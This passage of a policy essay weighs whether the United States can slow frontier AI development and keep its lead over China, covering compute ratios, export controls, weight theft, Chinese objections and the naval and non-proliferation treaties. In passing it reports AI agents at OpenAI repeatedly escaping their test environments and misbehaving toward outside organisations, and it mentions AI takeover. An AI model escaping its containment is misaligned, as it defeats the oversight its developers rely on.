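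Her case against the data advantage depends on how developers now train models. In pre-training, a model learns from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside companies from collecting their content. Chinese and American laboratories therefore train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, text. In post-training, developers use specialised data and practice tasks to teach the model particular skills. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share fell from 67% to a projected 7%. Surveillance footage and chat records are of little use in post-training, and China's industry for producing specialised data is young.

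Qian's other three topics concern what happens after a company finishes a model. Some people fear that China is ahead in everything except building frontier models, so a slowdown would take away America's only advantage. Qian objects that people often mistake China's ambitions for achievements and assume that a few striking examples are typical.

China's leading AI companies are well behind their American rivals in revenue and users. The top six together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

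China's reputation for rapid adoption also looks doubtful. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian-language summary of an article in the journal of that name, reports that American companies use cloud computing more than twice as often as their Chinese competitors and that the American market for business software is about ten times larger. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek found they lacked the systems to collect and process the necessary data. Figures in OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* support the reputation, but they are government targets and a claim by Baidu, which sells AI services. The Chinese government wants AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and Baidu claims that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents in core work.

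Open models are China's most convincing advantage. Trivium China reports that about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from Chinese ones. In one week of October, DeepSeek processed 35.1% of the text handled by the 20 most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models. OhmyNews adds that American models remain ahead in spending. OpenRouter's users may also be unusually willing to switch to cheaper models, since its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI.

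### Advantages that could matter over several years

Qian asks what could change the race during a limited period of pacing. Some of the strengths she dismisses could matter more if a slowdown lasted five years.

Electricity could be an advantage for China, but only if it solves its chip problem. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory. If China learned to make enough advanced chips and memory, it could probably find the power to run them more easily than the United States could. China's memory production would therefore be a more useful indicator for Washington to track than its number of power stations.

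Talent could also shift. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and more of them are staying there to work. Qian says that American laboratories attract people with money, plentiful compute and a view of frontier research. A long cap on research compute would reduce both the compute and the view of frontier research they can offer. Few people would move because of a six-month slowdown, but one with no clear end might influence where a student chooses to build a career.

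The influence of open models can grow from year to year. *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* (Homeland Security News Wire) reports that the Japanese company Rakuten based its largest model, which received government funding, on DeepSeek V3, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of a Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation, which could help spread Chinese models further. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing is pursuing widespread use of its models because the dominant AI power may not be the one with the best model.

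If he is right, a long slowdown is risky because it would give cheap Chinese models more time to become good enough for most jobs, and fewer customers would then pay extra for American ones. But China gained its position in open models while American companies were developing AI as fast as they could, so racing evidently doesn't prevent it. The United States could compete more directly by offering cheaper models and better products, and it could do so while slowing frontier development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* likewise recommends competing in applications.

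### How large a lead would be enough

"Get ahead first" is a condition for slowing down, but nobody has said when the United States would meet it. Amodei wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" so that democracies have room to slow down. This condition can never be met, because any lead could be larger. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially" and concluded that America should keep its lead. Companies have used the same argument against rules much milder than a slowdown. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

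A government that took the condition seriously would have to choose how to measure a lead. China is clearly behind on a general index of capabilities, but Kimi K3 was briefly ahead of the best American models it was compared with on front-end coding. A government that required a lead on every test might never have one. It would do better to choose the abilities it fears most, such as cyberattack, and check whether China's best models have them.

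The United States would also need to set a minimum lead, based on what the lead is for. Suppose it needs three months to repair the software flaws that a new model can find before a rival has a similar model. The minimum lead is then three months. If the best estimate of the current lead is 7 months, give or take 1.5, a cautious government would assume 5.5 months and be willing to lose 2.5 of them. At half speed, with no drafting and no other restrictions on China, it could slow down for five months before it had to reconsider. The margin for error matters because China might keep its best model secret. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's much larger stock of chips makes pacing feasible, but still lists an accidental loss of the lead among the objections to his view.

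The minimum lead has to be fixed in advance, or it can be raised whenever the lead grows. If Washington had required a six-month lead when Sacks thought it was three to six months, his June estimate would have met the condition. An independent body would need to measure the lead, because companies and officials who oppose a slowdown have a reason to report that China is close.

Finally, the government would have to decide which ways of getting ahead are acceptable. Qian notes that the United States could widen the gap by pushing its AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the process that Amodei most wants to slow down. Export controls and better protection against theft avoid this problem, but a growing American lead could still frighten Beijing into acting before the lead became permanent. Washington could name a lead at which it would stop trying to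 pull further ahead, but China would have little cause to believe it, for the reason Fearon gave.

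## The case that the leading state can slow down and stay ahead

A lead of six or seven months leaves little room for a slowdown. In his October 2026 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Parrack argues that the lead should be measured in compute rather than in models. He puts America several years ahead of China in compute, though its models are only a few months ahead. A country with far more chips could slow its research and speed up again if its rival came too close.

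Parrack assumes that pacing makes sense for safety reasons and asks only whether the United States can do it and stay ahead. His argument supports limits on research, such as a cap on research compute, but not a moratorium on data centres, because that would stop the United States from adding to the advantage he relies on.

### The size of the compute advantage

Parrack estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much AI compute as China, but other estimates range widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the total and China 12%, a ratio of 6.4 to 1, while 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16 to 1. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different things. For example, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia add to the compute that China uses but not to the compute on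 Chinese soil.

A lead of several years in chips produces a much shorter lead in models, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, equates a tenfold advantage in compute with one to two years of progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. On that estimate, each doubling of compute adds a little over 3 months, so a company could give up half its compute and fall back by only about that much.

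### From compute to research speed

To estimate research speed, Parrack compares individual companies. He gives a leading American laboratory about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The ratio is smaller than 9 presumably because more companies share America's chips. With more compute, a laboratory can run more experiments at once and use more AI agents as researchers, but its speed does not rise in proportion because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack suggests that the American laboratory might be 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. He is therefore assuming that research speed grows with compute raised to a power, α, of about 0.5.

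The estimate also assumes that both laboratories have equally capable models and devote similar shares of their compute to research. If the American laboratory used 40% of its chips for research and the Chinese one used 70%, the American advantage in research compute would fall from 3.5 times to 2 times, and its advantage in speed would fall to 1.4 times. The American advantage is larger over smaller Chinese companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

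The value of α is the most uncertain part. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* argues that adding more agents in parallel helps to finish many tasks sooner, but that the gains diminish quickly on the hardest problems. If α were 0.2, a 3.5-fold edge in compute would make research only about 1.3 times as fast. Evidence from inside the companies is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight, so running more agents on extra chips is not yet equivalent to adding complete researchers. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, where progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's estimates of that speedup ranged from 1.3 to 3 times,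 and Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

If Parrack's figures are right, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% (1/3.5) of its own research compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that reduces its research on new capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19%. A company that started with 3.5 times the research compute of its Chinese counterpart could make that cut and remain about level with it.

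But at equal research speed, China would progress faster than America because it also benefits from drafting. If American laboratories do research 1.9 times as fast, their lead should be growing, but it has stayed at around half a year since early 2025. One explanation is that for every 1.9 units of American progress, Chinese laboratories make 1 unit on their own and get the other 0.9 by drafting. The share of China's progress that depends on America's (d in the formula for leads) would then be about 0.47.

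With that value, if the United States slowed to China's research speed, a 7-month lead would shrink to about 4 months in a year. Parrack also suggests that the United States could increase its lead by using twice as much compute for research as China. By the same calculation, its lead would still shrink, to about 5.4 months, unless it also blocked roughly 40% of the drafting. Chips alone could make the loss from a slowdown much smaller, but the United States would probably still lose some of its lead.

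### From compute to AI labour

Compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. Parrack argues that if American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could deploy about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute left for running models grows if China concentrates on research. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses 0.5 for research, it has 0.5 left to run its models. The United States matches China's research and has 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much as China.

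This figure assumes that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If China ran a single national project and four American companies each matched it, the companies would use 2 units in total, leaving the United States with 7 units, 14 times what China had left. For a national ratio of R to 1 and n American companies that each match half of China's compute, the advantage in deployment is 2R − n.

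| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Deployment advantage if one company matches China's research | Deployment advantage if four companies each match it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (80,000 Hours) | 31 to 1 | 28 to 1 |
| 9 (Parrack) | 17 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
| 6.4 (RAND, 2025) | about 12 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |
| 2 (illustration) | 3 to 1 | nothing left to deploy |

The number of companies can determine whether the United States has any advantage left when the national ratio is small, but it makes little difference when the ratio is large.

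The United States can't have 1.9 times China's research speed and 17 times its AI labour at once, because both need the same chips. If every American company put 64% of its compute into research, as Larsen and Dean's example company does, at most 3.2 of the 9 units would remain for other uses, about 6.5 times what China had left. On these numbers, pacing would more than double the amount of AI that the United States could put to work. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly define pacing as giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or the spread of existing AI once automated research passes a danger threshold.

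The deployment advantage seems better supported than the one in research speed. RAND likewise found that China's shortage of compute limits how widely it can deploy AI and how many laboratories it can support. The value of the additional AI workers is less certain. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, but an attacker needs only one weak point among the thousands of systems being defended. Most American chips belong to companies with paying customers, so the government would need some way to obtain them in an emergency. Having nine times as many AI workers also would not help much if they were doing the wrong jobs. Alexander notes that China hopes to win with less capable models by installing them in robots, drones and factories while American models answer users' questions.

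### Setbacks and stolen models

Parrack also argues that moving too fast already wastes time, so pacing would lose less of it. He compares a developer to a long-distance runner, who may finish sooner by not sprinting. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

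If a company working at full speed loses 2 months of the year to setbacks, it makes 10 months of progress, the same as a company working steadily at 83% of full speed. A company working at half speed would keep up only if the faster one lost 6 months. The claim therefore supports a mild slowdown much better than a severe one. It also assumes that slower companies have fewer accidents, although an agent could escape from a badly designed test at any pace. When one company stops, its American competitors can keep working, so the country loses less time than the company does.

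The other claim concerns theft. A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them gets the finished model without having to train it. Parrack calls an American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight. He cites a 2024 RAND study on securing model weights and writes that frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help.

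Since 2024, California has passed SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights but not to reach any particular level of security. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly got out of their test environments. Astral Codex Ten points out that the same defences keep agents in and spies out, though the escapes don't prove that a spy could get in. Attackers also have better tools, now that Chinese models are close to American ones in cyber capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* considers it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights, but offers no evidence.

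The risk of theft makes the lead less valuable, so the United States gives up less by slowing down. Whether it should slow down to improve security is a separate question. Suppose a year of pacing would cut the lead from 7 months to 4, and that without pacing China has a 50% chance of stealing the best model, which would eliminate the lead. The expected lead without pacing is 3.5 months, and pacing would increase it only if it reduced the chance of theft below 12.5%. That reduction would be hard to achieve in a year, and a slowdown would not achieve it unless companies used the time to improve their security. A government could require those improvements without limiting research.

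If China stole America's best model, it would still have about a ninth as many chips as America to run it on, so Parrack's argument about AI labour would hold even if America lost its lead in capability.

### If China pools its compute

Parrack considers three ways the compute argument could fail. In one, China combines its chips in a single project and the United States can't do the same. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals. It judged that China had enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs, which then used about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as those runs grew to between 300,000 and 500,000.

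If China pooled its compute in one project, a cap on American companies could put that project ahead of each of them. If five American companies split the 9 units equally, each would have 1.8, and the Chinese project would have 1. At full speed, each American company could do research about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese project. Under a cap that limited research to 30% of its compute, each company would have only 0.54 units for research, and the Chinese project would be over a third faster.

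Pooling all its chips would leave China with no compute to serve customers or support other laboratories. If it pooled only half, each of the five American companies could roughly match it under the same cap. Pooling may also become less useful as models grow. CSIS expects training a single frontier model to take millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, and China's overall chip shortage would then matter more.

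The United States could respond with a joint project of its own, but competing companies would have to share secrets, and competition law might hinder it. It would be simpler to set the cap relative to the largest Chinese project rather than as a fixed percentage. Washington would then need to know how large that project was, and a secret project could use up most of the safety margin before American officials noticed.

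### If export controls fail

The compute advantage could also disappear. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. An Asia Society essay counters that people overstate both how fast China is replacing American chips and how good the replacements are. The AI Futures Project similarly forecast that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would still be trying to catch up in 2027 and 2028. SMIC lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the best chips, and only one company, ASML, has managed to build those machines.

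Washington could also give up the advantage voluntarily. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports a plan to sell China chips that are about 18 months behind the best. Nvidia's H200, one of the older American designs, has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, then China's best chip. Alexander cites a projection that large sales could reduce America's advantage in chips added in a single year to about 2 to 1. The advantage in total stock would change more slowly.

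The existing stock offers some protection during a short slowdown. Suppose the United States starts with 9 units and adds 4 a year, while China starts with 1 and adds 2. The ratio falls from 9 to 1 to about 4.3 to 1 after one year and 3 to 1 after three. The remaining lead may be enough for one year of pacing, but it leaves little margin if several American companies have to match a pooled Chinese project.

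Loose export controls would shrink America's lead whether or not the country slowed down, so this objection is partly an argument for better controls. But if a research cap reduced American demand for new chips, Nvidia would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. Under Parrack's version of pacing, companies would use the spare chips to serve customers, which should limit the problem if there were enough customers.

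### If the lead disappears by accident

The United States might also misjudge its lead and fall behind. American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the lead that public release dates suggest, and the longer lead gives the United States a little more room for error. Chinese companies could start holding models back too, though, especially if Beijing knew that China was about to take the lead.

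The spare compute would help the United States recover a lost lead. If China got two months ahead and the United States returned to full speed, with research 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would catch up in a little over two months. In practice it would take longer, because companies would have to move chips from serving customers back to research and restart projects they had put aside.

Recovery is much less certain if better AI speeds up research. Suppose being six months ahead doubles a country's research speed. A Chinese lead of about 5.5 months would then cancel the American advantage in compute, and beyond that point the United States would keep falling behind. A policy of catching up later is therefore safe only if the US government can detect a small Chinese lead and lift the cap quickly. Lifting the cap while the United States still led by some agreed minimum would be safer still.

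### Ordinary safety rules and large slowdowns

Alexander also argued that compute would keep America ahead, but he was defending much milder rules, such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These laws require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic risks and report what they find, and forbid them to punish whistleblowers.

He estimated the cost of the tests from the budgets of two nonprofits that do similar testing, METR at $5 million a year and Apollo Research at $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he assumed $25 million, which would add at most 0.1% to the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a model like GPT-6. People who work at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1%. He allowed another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If America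 could otherwise train a model 10 times as large as China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times.

The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to threaten a tenfold advantage. It also leaves out any costs to companies that use AI. Alexander thinks Colorado's 2024 AI law could do more harm than the safety laws, because it requires schools, hospitals and small businesses to carry out assessments and give notices, and extra compute would not make up for slower adoption.

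A large slowdown would take far more compute away from research. Larsen and Dean propose limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of a company's compute, with independent auditors to check. Their example company would lose 77% of its research compute, compared with 2% under ordinary safety rules. If research speed follows the square root of compute, the safety rules would slow research by about 1% and the cap would slow it by about half. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, but they expect that to be too little time to prevent AI from taking over. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a stricter option, a temporary pause in which companies could have to spend all their compute on running existing models, which would stop research regardless of how many chips America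 had.

Alexander acknowledges that rules could one day slow American AI substantially, and that fear of China would then be a relevant objection. According to thezvi in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a later essay by Alexander opposes the view that a country should heavily restrict AI on its own while others race. His 1–2% estimate is good evidence against the claim that audits and disclosure would let China win the race. The case for halving the speed of research must instead rest on Parrack's argument, whose assumptions are less certain.

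### What would refute the compute argument

A falling compute ratio would be the clearest warning. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls America's lead in data centres fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition are making them harder to build. The largest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion in 2026, but spending is a poor measure of compute if the chips have no electricity. It would be better to count the working chips each country can use, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

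Companies could test the link between compute and research speed by publishing what happens when they reallocate their chips. If a company gave up 70% of its research compute, its research would slow by about 45% under a square-root relationship. If it slowed by only 10%, a cap that size would have little effect on progress and so provide very little extra time for safety work. America also couldn't rely on its spare chips to recover a lost lead.

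Proof that China had stolen a frontier model would undermine any plan based on a lead in capability, but it would not undermine the advantage in AI labour. That advantage would be in doubt if companies freed large amounts of compute and found no valuable use for it.

A slowdown would be the most direct test. If American companies slowed their research to China's speed for a year, a 7-month lead would drop to about 4 months, according to Parrack's figures and assuming a steady rate of drafting. If the lead instead dropped to 1 month, that would suggest China had depended very little on American progress. If China pulled ahead without a larger share of the world's chips, the United States would have overestimated the advantage its compute gave it.

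## The case that limits freeze the ranking of states

If Parrack is right and the United States can slow down without losing first place, other countries have a reason to object, because they might have to accept the rank they held when the limit began. Chinese officials and state newspapers raised this objection within days of Amodei's September essay, and countries with no frontier developer have their own version of it. Japan made the same objection about battleships in 1921, and India made it about nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

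### Speed limits, ceilings and cut-off dates

Only some limits would preserve the ranking of states. Suppose the United States leads China by 7 months of progress, but China makes 6 months of progress in the time the United States makes 5. China would catch up in 35 months. If both countries halved their speed, it would catch up in 70 months, so the limit would only postpone the change. But if both developed AI at exactly the same agreed maximum speed, the lead would stay at 7 months for as long as the agreement lasted.

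A ceiling on capability would let the country that is behind catch up. If neither the United States nor China could go more than 12 months of progress beyond today's best American models, American companies would reach the ceiling in a year. Chinese companies would reach it about 4 months later, and the two countries would then be level. A cut-off date would be the most rigid limit. If only countries that had trained a frontier model by a certain date could train another, no other country could ever join them.

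Amodei's plan includes a speed limit and capability thresholds that would at first apply only to companies in democratic countries. By themselves, these limits would help China catch up, so the complaint that the plan would keep China in second place depends almost entirely on its export controls.

### Beijing's objections

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The day before, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. Chen also warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system and critical infrastructure.

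Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, made the case in more detail. Its editors called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported, and accused him of wanting to throttle China first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards. According to *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, they objected to the ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, the action against distillation, and tighter security against theft of model weights. They also argued that excluding Chinese companies would make people more likely to lose control of AI.

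The charge about throttling first is close to what Amodei wrote. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that the measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The editors called this a hidden agenda, although he had published it. Their objection to better security is weaker, because a company can't control who uses its models unless it can protect the weights from thieves in any country.

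The argument about loss of control has some support. Many Chinese laboratories lack the compute for extensive safety training and have concentrated on capabilities instead, according to industry observers cited in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026). Chip controls could make this worse, though a laboratory that received more chips might use those for capabilities too.

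The most serious objection came from Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms commentator, who told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself. Amodei accepts that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he also wants to restrict China's chips and widen the American lead. If China agreed to slow down on these terms, it would face both the speed limit and the chip controls while the United States faced only the speed limit, so China would be agreeing to fall further behind. Critics use this combination as their main evidence that pacing is meant to preserve America's rank.

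Other experts quoted by the newspaper made broader accusations. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), several said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China. One of them, Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because each wants only its competitors to do so. Global Times chooses whom it quotes, so these comments are better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of what Chinese specialists believe. Ma's prediction also looks too strong, since Anthropic has delayed training its next model, though only by six weeks.

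China objected to the controls before the pacing proposal was made. In June, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily ran *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which criticised Anthropic's May policy paper for urging Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. This suggests the controls are a large part of what Beijing dislikes. Removing them might still not be enough to change Beijing's position, if Schaefer is right that it doesn't regard its own progress as the problem. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's refusal reflects current tensions and could change if Chinese companies found signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

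### Why proponents combine pacing with export controls

Amodei needs the controls to keep his promise that a coordinated slowdown would not end the United States' lead. He also considers a Chinese lead dangerous in itself, so he would probably want the controls even if nobody slowed down.

Anthropic gave another reason in its May paper, arguing that tighter export controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety. Critics fear exactly this kind of locked-in lead. The two sides therefore largely agree about what the controls are for, but disagree about whether a secure American lead would be good for anyone else.

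A larger American lead probably would not make China more willing to talk. A government with no hope of winning soon might see less reason to race, but it might also refuse any agreement that confirmed its inferiority. So far, China has responded to the controls mainly by trying to depend less on American chips. Beijing has avoided buying Nvidia's H200 so that its own chip industry can grow, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. China can also retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American companies need for missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components. China would therefore not have to accept whatever limit the United States offered.

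### China's preference for open models

Chinese leaders promote open models as a way for countries to share in AI and have shown little interest in slowing its development. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi Jinping urged countries to embrace the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* reported that in September he proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. Global Times claims that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. That figure overstates the number of users, since one developer may download the same model many times.

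Some Chinese researchers support openness because they distrust American companies. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a popular blog post that a few companies might keep the most advanced AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak systems. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wants the best AI to be open and cheap and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. Liu also expects AI to match his own skills within a year, but he keeps working on it because he thinks other companies would build it anyway. American developers give much the same reason for not slowing down alone.

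Open models also suit a country in second place. Chinese companies would struggle to charge high prices for models that are slightly worse than America's, but giving those models away can win users and put pressure on American prices. Beijing might value openness less if a Chinese company had the best model. It also does not oppose all restrictions, since developers in China must pass government safety and content reviews before they release a model.

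### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no company near the frontier and would have little say in an agreement between the United States and China. Kumari points out in *AI slow down* (2026) that they could lose influence over the rules if the two powers come to see AI mainly as a race. China has appealed to this concern for some time. In September 2025, a vice foreign minister told a United Nations meeting that all countries have a right to develop AI and should take an equal part in decisions about it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). In June 2026, a ministry spokeswoman said that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (China Daily, 2026).

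China's new Shanghai-based organisation for AI cooperation is meant to give such countries a voice. Its 29 founding members include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, but no major Western democracy. According to Hajdari, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years. Even if only the other 28 founders shared them, each would get about 36 places a year, which would be useful but wouldn't give any of them a frontier developer.

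The United States has mostly treated these countries as customers. In July, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to advertise American AI and to describe building rival systems from the ground up as a waste of time and resources. He may be right that it is wasteful, but following his advice would leave other countries permanently dependent on foreign suppliers.

Pacing could help or harm these countries, depending on the rule. If the frontier slowed while open models kept improving, anyone could download a model closer to the frontier. If a capability threshold prevented developers from publishing weights, countries that build their national models on Chinese ones would lose their main way of keeping up. These countries also benefit when suppliers compete. After Huawei bid to build AI data centres for Egypt's government, Washington hurried to prepare a counteroffer, according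 to NDTV. A deal between Washington and Beijing might leave buyers like Egypt with less bargaining power. But these countries would also suffer if a swarm of agents took over much of the internet, so they have an interest in safety as well as access.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty is the clearest example of a limit that ranked states. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships that they could hardly afford. On 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building for ten years and scrap many of the ships they had. Five countries signed the treaty the following February. It limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers.

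| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Aircraft carriers allowed (tons) | Capital ships Hughes first proposed to scrap (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 845,740 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 583,375 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 448,928 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | none |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | none |

The limits for the three largest navies set a ratio of 5:5:3. This gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage, but it had wanted 70%. Its naval planners believed a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about 50% larger than the defending one. At 70%, the American fleet would be only 43% larger than Japan's, but at 60% it would be 67% larger, which by this rule of thumb was enough to win.

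American codebreakers under Herbert Yardley were reading the cables between Tokyo and its delegates. In late November, they learned that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, so Hughes knew he could hold out for it. But a limit of 65% would have given Japan only another 26,250 tons, less than one battleship of the maximum size the treaty allowed. The greater damage may have come in 1931, when Yardley described the operation in a book that sold well in Japan and helped opponents of the treaty argue that the Americans had cheated Japan.

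Japan had good reasons to accept. The navy was taking nearly a third of the national budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, understood that Japan would lose a building race against American industry. The United States also promised not to add to its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have trouble fighting near Japan. The treaty therefore left Japan fairly secure in its own region despite its lower naval limit.

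The ratio held for battleships but didn't settle which navy was stronger. The treaty didn't limit the number of cruisers, as long as none weighed more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches, so navies built cruisers of just that size. Japan also designed an aircraft carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to weigh less than 10,000 tons because carriers that small did not count towards its total. The London treaty of 1930 ended this exemption and limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It gave Japan about 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines, but heavy cruisers stayed at about 60%, which infuriated officers who had never accepted the ratio.

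Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty two years later. By the end of 1941, its navy had reached roughly 70% of America's tonnage, partly because Congress had for years paid for fewer ships than the treaties allowed. Japanese planners expected this to fall to about 30% by 1944 because the United States was now building as fast as it could. The expected decline was one of their reasons for going to war at once, which is an example of the commitment problem. During the war, the United States completed 17 large carriers of the *Essex* class alone.

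The limits applied to all three navies but most restrained the one with the largest industrial base, so Japan ranked higher than it would have without them. Chinese leaders who fear second place might consider whether a joint limit on AI development could help them in the same way.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a member as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China qualified by little more than two years, with its first test in October 1964. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check its nuclear materials.

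Ireland had campaigned at the United Nations since the late 1950s for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries began to sign it in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. For their part, the nuclear states agreed not to help others get nuclear weapons, to share civilian nuclear technology, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for disarmament and no penalty for failing to achieve it.

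Countries without the weapons had several reasons to accept this unequal bargain. They wanted reactors, and many had no plans to build a bomb. A country that gave up the option also gained some assurance that its neighbours would do the same. West Germany and Japan already had American protection, though both took more than five years to ratify after signing. Some governments refused to accept the division forever, so the treaty at first ran for only 25 years. In 1995, its members extended it indefinitely, which made the ranking permanent while the nuclear states still had their weapons.

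India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's government considered it discriminatory, and in 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and Israel has never confirmed that it has any. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

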